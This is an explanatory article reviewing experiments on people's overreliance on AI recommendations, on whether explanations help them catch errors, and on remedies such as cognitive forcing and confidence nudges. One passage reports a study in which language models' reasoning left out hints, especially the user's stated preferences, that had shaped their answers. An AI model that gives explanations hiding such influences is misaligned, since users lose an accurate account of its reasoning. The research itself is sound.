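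These figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

Higher stakes don't always encourage people to check an algorithm's recommendations, as the bail judges facing reelection showed. People have a reason to check when they are paid for correct answers, but fear of blame can be a reason to comply.

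### Is "cognitive surrender" new?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave propose calling AI a System 3, which can support or replace a person's thinking. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In "cognitive offloading", by contrast, people deliberately hand over part of a task but keep reasoning, as when they use a calculator.

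They also distinguish surrender from automation bias. In their view, automation bias concerns specific errors people make with automated tools, while surrender is a broader tendency to depend on AI for one's judgements and stop deliberating altogether.

Automation bias, as Mosier and Skitka described it, includes letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's version as the tendency to adopt automated advice without independently checking it. Both descriptions fit a participant who types in a chatbot's answer to a puzzle without working through it.

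The new part of the claim is that people stop reasoning and come to regard the AI's answer as their own. Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants used the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they were, but didn't measure this directly. When they pooled the three experiments, they counted a case as surrender if a participant consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. By that definition, a participant who reached the wrong answer of 10 cents by her own reasoning, then asked the chatbot for a second opinion and got 10 cents again, would count as having surrendered.

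Researchers could test whether people stop reasoning by recording participants' answers and reasons before they open the chat. They could also show other participants the same wrong answer from a simple automated tool or a person. If participants reasoned much less when the answer came from the chatbot, a separate name for the effect might be useful. For now, "automation bias" covers the behaviour in these experiments. Chatbots may make that bias more common because they offer a ready answer to almost any question.

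### Expertise and self-confidence

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still misread most of the images shown with a wrong suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable effect of expertise among tutors. In that study, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They judged some examples alone and others with GPT-4's verdict, which was right 80 per cent of the time. The table leaves out the rounds in which GPT-4 also explained its verdict.

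| | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct overall, with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong on the examples GPT-4 got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on the examples GPT-4 got wrong, with AI | 66.0% | 75.5% |

GPT-4's mistakes raised the error rate by about 14 points among tutors and 22 among the public, so tutors relied on it less when it was wrong. But they also relied on it less when it was right. From the figures in the table, its correct verdicts improved tutors' accuracy on those examples by only four or five points, compared with about nine for the public. Because GPT-4 was right four times as often as it was wrong, the public gained more from it overall. (The difference in overall accuracy was significant when Chen and colleagues averaged all the rounds, but not in the round shown here.)

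The tutors were no better than the public at this task when they worked alone. Their training may have made them more confident without making them more accurate, which would explain why they rejected good and bad advice alike. The very experienced radiologists, however, improved their results on images with wrong suggestions and did no worse on images with correct ones. So expertise probably helps when it lets people recognise a mistake, and can do harm when it only makes them less willing to take advice.

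In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 skilled, experienced trivia players who competed in two tournaments in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then decided whether to change its answer. By the researchers' count, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 per cent of cases and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9 per cent.

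These rates are much lower than in most of the experiments so far. The players' expertise is one possible reason. Others are that they answered before they saw any advice, discussed it with each other, and could compare two suggestions.

Teams were much more vulnerable when one AI repeated their own mistake, and then missed a correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues found that highly skilled teams were especially prone to this error, and attribute it to overconfidence in their first answers. The checking model could also explain it, because agreement makes a mistake seem less likely and so gives people less reason to look for one. The participant who heard "10 cents" from the chatbot after reaching that answer herself was in the same position.

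Other research supports a link between self-confidence and resistance to advice. In Rosbach's study, pathology experts relied less on the AI if they were more confident when working alone or had more professional experience. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. It also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating AI output more actively. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether the more confident workers caught more errors.

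The pathology experts, however, relied more on the AI when they felt confident in the estimates they made after seeing its advice. A person's confidence in an answer after consulting an AI may reflect the AI's influence more than the person's own knowledge.

### Early experience with a system

In the checking model, a run of good advice makes an error seem less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and Chen and colleagues made GPT-4's first five verdicts correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes research in which people's first interactions with a system strongly shaped how they used it later.

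Gor and colleagues could observe this during a tournament because the players knew nothing about the AI systems at the start. In part of the game, an AI could answer for its team without anyone reviewing the answer first, and the team could lose points if the answer was wrong. Teams could prevent an AI from doing this by muting it, and the AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it.

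Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have if they had never muted an AI. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than the best possible moment, often after the team had already lost points because of the AI. That is a harsh standard, because to find the best moment the teams would have had to know in advance which questions the AI would get wrong.

Checking a system less isn't always a problem if experience has shown that it is reliable. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in a hundred cases and its users catch half of them, so five remain. A better version makes three mistakes, and its users stop checking, so all three remain. Checking less is most dangerous when a system performs well on easy cases at first and people then trust it with harder ones.

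People who trust AI more may check it less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in reported trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But attitudes to AI did not predict reliance in the experiments with physicians and a fictitious drug. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied heavily on the chatbot.

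### Seeing the advice first

Someone who forms an opinion before seeing an algorithm's advice has already done part of the work of checking it. If the advice differs from her answer, she can tell that at least one of them is wrong. Someone who sees the advice first can't make this comparison unless she then works through the problem herself.

Rosbach's pathology experts made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and had probably forgotten most of them by then. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier ones. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. The order may explain some of the difference, but the task may too, because in another study the paper cites, general practitioners moved about 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's assessment of cancer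 risk.

Many search engines and writing programs now show AI answers without being asked. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the chatbot's advice automatically, and participants without stakes answered 7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 11 per cent in the previous experiment, where participants had to request the advice. The two experiments used different samples, so the gap may not mean much. Participants in the earlier experiment also requested advice on more than five of the six questions, so displaying it automatically was unlikely to make things much worse.

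### Long, fluent and confident answers

A chatbot's style can affect whether people suspect a mistake and how easily they find it. A fluent answer may sound like an expert's, and a long one takes more work to check. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

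People's confidence in their own judgements can also follow the confidence that an AI expresses, as it did in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), another experiment that Koch describes. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and feedback only reduced it. This could weaken the protection that self-confidence seems to offer against overreliance, because people whose confidence comes from an AI have no better reason to reject its mistakes.

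A chatbot's tone would help people decide when to check its answers if it sounded confident only when it was likely to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current models often sound confident by default and can't reliably express uncertainty. In the trivia tournaments, the AI systems gave a confidence score with each answer, but when they disagreed with the humans, those scores were little better than chance for deciding who was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI gave the same answer with 87 per cent confidence, and the other answered carbon with 93 per cent. The team kept its answer, but it would have lost the points if it had followed the more confident AI.

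## Do explanations help people notice a wrong recommendation?

The AI that answered "carbon" in the trivia tournament gave a confidence of 93 per cent, which didn't help the players see that it was wrong. Giving a reason might have helped. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the element midway between them is number 7. If the AI had added that carbon is number 6, anyone on the team could have spotted the mistake by counting.

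Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. They hope that a person who can see the reason for a recommendation will be able to accept the recommendation when the reason is good and reject it when the reason is bad. The explanation may be highlighted words or data, the formula behind a prediction, or a few sentences from a language model.

Researchers test this by giving one group recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with explanations. The explanations help people notice wrong recommendations only if they widen the gap between how often people follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. Higher accuracy in the group with explanations isn't enough to show this. In the first section's hundred decisions, the algorithm was more accurate than the person, so someone who followed it more often at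 random also made more correct decisions.

### Highlighted words and visible formulas

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in many early successes of explainable AI, the AI was more accurate than people, so an explanation could look successful merely by persuading people to follow the AI. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with explained advice 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent.

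Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the law questions.

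People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people suggests that explanations can encourage people to follow wrong advice partly because they highlight evidence for only one answer. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights only the praise, a reader can stop there and never reach the complaint. When the AI highlighted words supporting both answers, its explanations did less to encourage people to follow wrong advice, but these participants were also less accurate overall than those who saw highlights for only one answer.

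Highlights show only part of how a system reached its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people can see the whole calculation. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some could also see the model's formula, which used either two facts about the apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight.

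In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, though following it would have made them more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula corrected less of this error than people who saw only the model's prediction.

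Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected its errors better than their counterparts had in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants also read a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among those participants, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

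### Reasons for the price of a used car

These early systems were simple classifiers and formulas, but a language model can give reasons that read much more like an expert's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or judging used cars whether the asking price of each of 16 cars was reasonable. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 12 of the 16 cars. Half the participants also saw a short written rationale.

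| | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Rationales raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points. People accepted more good advice and resisted bad advice about as well as before, but Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the rationales helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

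Their reason is that people with rationales followed the AI more often both when it was right (by 4.7 points) and when it was wrong (by 2.3 points), and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often would have raised accuracy even if people had done so indiscriminately. Across all the cars, participants with rationales followed it about 4.1 points more often. If that increase had been the same for right and wrong verdicts, they would have gained about three correct decisions in a hundred and lost about one. That net gain accounts for two of the three points by which accuracy rose.

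The remaining point could be a small improvement in judgement, but the experiment can't show whether it is, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. Participants would have been right more often if they had ignored the rationales and always agreed with the AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The most accurate group was right 66.9 per cent of the time.

Some participants also saw how the AI rated the car from its photographs alone and from its technical details alone. When these two ratings agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow right advice (80.0 per cent, compared with 70.8 without them) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0 per cent, compared with 37.5). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the ratings agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation.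 When the ratings disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

Other experiments have produced similar results. Mishra and colleagues report that highlighted words in the hotel-review study from the first section led people to follow correct advice more often, without making them worse at resisting wrong advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong.

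### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent. For example, a navigation app could state that it chose a route "because our analysis found it to be the best". This sounds like a reason but adds no information to the recommendation. Psychologists call such statements placebic explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues as evidence that these explanations can increase trust.

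If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, they don't need to read it closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Later in the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. The researchers had meant to use it to exclude careless participants, but 87 per cent of those shown it missed it. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making their final choice.

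The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent alone to 72.3 per cent with the AI, so they weren't simply careless. But they spent only about half as long on a suggestion when it agreed with their first answer as when it didn't, and the hidden instruction appeared with an easy case on which the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that people give an explanation the least attention when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

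When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Both figures combine people who saw explanations with people who didn't, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of explanations.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New to AI, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% |
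| New to AI, written explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced with AI, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Experienced with AI, written explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Written explanations were very persuasive to people new to AI, but persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. For people with experience of AI, the gap between right and wrong advice was about 14 points with written explanations and 15 across all formats. Bar charts presenting the same information did even worse with this group, who switched 59.0 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong and 53.0 per cent when it was right.

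Spillner and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory. They tested written explanations and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, which had about the same accuracy but may have been wrong about different students. Some of the difference between formats could therefore come from differences in the AIs' mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

### The feeling of having understood

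An explanation can also make people think they understand more than they do. Many people feel sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which explanations of an AI model led people to overestimate how well they understood it.

People who feel they understand a recommendation have less reason to check it further, because an error seems unlikely once the reasoning appears to make sense. This is a plausible reason why explanations raise acceptance, but few of these experiments measured both people's sense of understanding and their reliance, so it is hard to say how much of the effect it explains.

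Even people who correctly understand a model may not notice when it is wrong. People who saw the two-fact formula for apartment prices predicted the model's output better than the other participants, so they did understand it. But knowing how the model calculated a price didn't tell them what an apartment with three bathrooms and two bedrooms was worth. To notice the error, they had to see that the apartment was unusual and ask whether the formula still made sense for it.

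### Reasons that the system did not use

The apartment formula was an exact account of how the model made its predictions, but most explanations of modern AI systems aren't exact. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer). A system can give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

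Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints into questions for 11 leading language models and checked, across over 9,000 cases, whether the models' step-by-step explanations mentioned them. The explanations almost never did, though the models usually acknowledged the hints when asked about them directly. Telling the models to report hints worked, but it also led them to report hints that didn't exist and made their answers less accurate.

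The test can't establish Mehta's conclusion that models notice these influences and choose not to report them. A model asked directly about a hint can find it by rereading the text, so its acknowledgement doesn't show that it had registered the hint as an influence when it first answered. Either way, a person who reads only the explanation won't learn about the hint.

The models followed hints about the user's preferences most often and mentioned them least. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that she suspects pneumonia and asks for its opinion. It agrees partly because of what she said, but gives only medical reasons. She may think its opinion is independent when it is partly based on hers.

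Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that an explanation can't be completely faithful when it comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it must sometimes misdescribe what the original does. They recommend that experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, instead of trying to explain its inner workings to users.

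Their argument shows that these explanations are imperfect, but an approximation can still be good enough, depending on what someone wants to find out. A regulator who suspects that a bank's system penalises applicants for their ethnicity needs to know what the system actually used, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would hide any such penalty.

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful explanation. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid or invalid however its author came up with it. A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee that people will notice a wrong answer. Participants in the apartment experiments had a perfectly faithful formula and still missed the model's errors.

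### Cheaper to check than to solve

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do sometimes protect people from wrong advice. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn.

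The last section's checking model explains these results. Suppose the AI picks the wrong exit one time in five, and a mistake is as bad for the participant as 100 seconds of extra work. A check that always catches the error is then worth 20 seconds of work to her on average. If she can only check by solving the maze herself, which takes a minute, checking isn't worth the effort. But if the AI draws its route, she can trace it in ten seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. The explanation helps because checking the route takes less work than solving the maze. It wouldn't help if she could solve the maze in ten seconds anyway, or if the route came as a page of written directions.

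Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept a recommendation only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This accounts for many of the disappointing results. Highlighted words in a beer review show what the classifier responded to, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the writer liked the beer. The rationale for a car's price described how the AI had weighed photographs and technical details that participants could already see, and added no new evidence about the car.

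Fok and Weld also believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Predictions are the clearest case. If the explanation for a risk score lists two earlier convictions, a judge can check the defendant's record for them, which would reveal a clerical error, but she can't check whether he will come to court next month. And when a system gives no warning, there is no warning to explain. The mammography system described in the third section left 14 cancers unmarked, and a better explanation of its marks wouldn't have pointed the people reading the mammograms to those cancers.

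Verification may be too strict a requirement, though, because an explanation can also help by giving someone a reason to doubt the answer. In Kim's experiment, inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. A reader who finds a contradiction doesn't yet know the right answer, but she knows to look for it elsewhere. However, a system can also give a bad reason for a right answer, so people who reject every answer with a flawed explanation will lose some good advice.

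*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses Fok and Weld's idea to score language models on whether their justifications help a reader judge if an answer is correct. It reports that rewriting justifications can raise the score, but only by adding outside information suited to the subject. This fits the used-car result, where a clearer account of the same information made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find.

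### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

One recent experiment seems to show that doctors can use a system's reasoning to catch its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

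| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct | Radiologists' improvement over working without AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

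Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors.

The last column of the table doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw the list of five, but that difference may be due more to the list than to the reasoning.

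Part of the improvement probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. That case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points if radiologists would otherwise have got it wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the others. But when they included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with little or no explanation. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most.

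When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 94.0 per cent of the time if its step-by-step reasoning contained errors and 90.8 per cent if it didn't. If they had been judging the diagnoses by the reasoning, the errors should have made them more suspicious. But the cases with flawed reasoning may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the reasoning. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists could have improved by following it more, like the people judging used cars.

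The results for the list of five are surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses before settling on one, and because people in Bansal's pilot study relied less on wrong advice when they saw evidence for both answers. But the reviews in that study were either positive or negative, so highlighting evidence for both covered every possible answer, whereas GPT-4's list omitted the correct diagnosis in a fifth of the cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

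### Evidence in the same window

If people need something to check an answer against, a system could show them its sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI fact-checking tool that judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants could use the tool's verdict or choose to do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

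One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

Participants used 73.4 per cent of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of its wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the experiments with cars or students. Explanations didn't significantly change either figure. Participants used a wrong verdict 39.5 per cent of the time when they saw an explanation of it, 32.1 per cent when they saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and 35.5 per cent when they saw neither.

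Warren and colleagues credit the documents, which participants named as a basis for their decisions more often than any other source of information. Most participants (64 per cent) opened both documents for every claim. In Kim's experiment, sources were links to outside websites, and people opened one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Putting the evidence in the same window made it easier to check, though people may also take more care when their task is to check facts.

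The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every participant had them. Researchers would need another group that saw the same verdicts without documents. The wide gap may also be partly due to the choice participants faced. Asking for more research is an easy way to express doubt and, unlike rejecting a price or a diagnosis, doesn't require deciding that the AI is wrong.

Explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. In the control group, 83 per cent opened them all, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups given explanations. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so many people apparently felt they could skip the originals. This did no measurable harm here, and some participants said the explanations helped them spot flaws in the AI's logic. But a summary can save time only if people skip some of what it summarises, and they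 then depend on its accuracy.

People who have access to evidence may still judge it badly. Some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources and participants didn't know where the numbers came from.

### One month's notice

Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation should help people notice a wrong recommendation if it points to something they can check themselves with less effort than working out the answer, and if that check usually gives a different result when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right.

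Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her flat with one month's notice, and it says yes. It might add that leases like hers generally allow this and that nothing about her situation suggests otherwise. She can't use this reason to check the answer, because it would sound just as convincing if the correct answer were no. But if the chatbot says that clause 14 of her lease lets either side end it with one month's notice, she can read the clause and find out in a minute that it says two months.

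Imagine a hundred tenants with similar questions, 80 of whom get a right answer. If they all receive the general explanation and find it convincing, they accept all hundred answers, including the 20 wrong ones. Now suppose that each answer cites a clause instead, and that the clause supports 76 of the 80 right answers and 3 of the 20 wrong ones. (In the other four right answers, the chatbot has cited the wrong clause.)

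| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The clause supports the answer | 76 | 3 |
| The clause doesn't support the answer | 4 | 17 |

Tenants who accept an answer only if the clause supports it will accept 79 of the 100 answers, of which 96 per cent are right. They will doubt the other 21, of which 17 are wrong. The check is useful because right answers pass it 95 per cent of the time and wrong ones only 15 per cent. If both passed equally often, as with the general explanation, the check would not help tenants tell right answers from wrong ones, however faithfully the explanation described how the chatbot reached its answer.

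The three wrong answers that pass are harder to deal with. Clause 14 may say one month, but clause 22 says nobody can use clause 14 during the first year. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context like this could be highly persuasive. To catch the mistake, the tenant would have to read the rest of the lease, which she had hoped to avoid by asking the chatbot.

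## What reduces overreliance, and what does it cost?

A tenant who knows which clause of her lease to read can check a chatbot's answer in a minute, but she may not bother. Most remedies for overreliance are meant to make people check more often or to show them which answers need checking. If a remedy only makes people more suspicious, they will reject more good advice along with the bad.

In the first section's hundred decisions, the algorithm is right in 25.5 of the 36 disagreements. If a remedy makes a person reject 10 percentage points more of the right advice, she loses about 2.6 correct decisions. To make up for them, she has to reject about 24 percentage points more of the wrong advice. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one only leads to another blood test, a remedy may be worthwhile even if it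 causes more mistakes than it prevents.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

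The researchers tested three forcing interfaces:

- *on demand*, which hid the suggestion until the participant clicked to see it;
- *update*, which made participants answer alone before they saw the suggestion;
- *wait*, which showed a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once. When the AI was wrong, people using those designs chose its ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using a forcing interface. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 per cent with the comparison designs, 27 per cent with a forcing interface and 49 per cent on the same meals with no AI. The three forcing interfaces did about equally well.

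Over all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67 per cent with forcing and 72 per cent without. In a hundred meals, people with forcing gained about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where the AI was right. The estimate of the loss is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but some loss must have offset the gain.

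Participants found the forcing interfaces more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who reported more trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like the most effective designs least. The correlation may have a simpler cause, because someone who trusts an AI is likely to follow its mistakes whatever the interface.

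They also found that forcing helped people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent in this group and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the advantage appeared only when people also had to choose the best replacement.

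### Forcing since 2021

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In one study 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and least likely with full explanations. This fits the maze experiments in the last section, since a path or a spelling correction is fairly easy to check once it is pointed out.

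Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied AI systems that state a plan before they write a text. Some of the 214 participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the AI's draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking one. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective questions.

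Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In their experiment, 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer first. The AI's advice was right 90 per cent of the time in the first ten cases, then 60, then 50, and in the last ten it was always wrong.

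The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 to 58 per cent as the system failed. In the last ten cases, those who had answered before seeing the advice were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. After the experiment, only one participant in eight mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

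Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice protects people from overreliance only if they are willing to keep that opinion when the AI disagrees. In the group that answered first, the physicians' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but the physicians became less confident in them. They had read at the start that the AI was 96 per cent accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the advice kept contradicting the physicians, they doubted their own judgement before they doubted the AI.

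### A traffic light for ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy that requires less effort. In their 2026 trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a nudge with two parts. The first was a reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, placed above the recommendation and meant to keep expectations realistic. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for each case, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families.

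Qazi and colleagues explain the colours in the trial's registration. Red means the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is at least that high but below 100 per cent, and green means it is 100 per cent. If ChatGPT were usually right 80 per cent of the time, an average of 65 per cent would give a red light and 90 per cent an orange one.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives this effect as an average over all six cases, without separating the three wrong recommendations from the three correct ones. Several very different results would produce the same average:

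- if the nudge made no difference when ChatGPT was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong;
- if it also made physicians doubt good advice, and so cost them 5 points on those cases, it must have added about 20 points on the others;
- if green lights encouraged physicians to accept good advice, the gain on wrong advice could have been well below 15 points.

The overall gain shows that any harm from correct recommendations was smaller than the benefit on wrong ones, at least when half the recommendations are wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, the second result would mean an average loss of 2.5 points.

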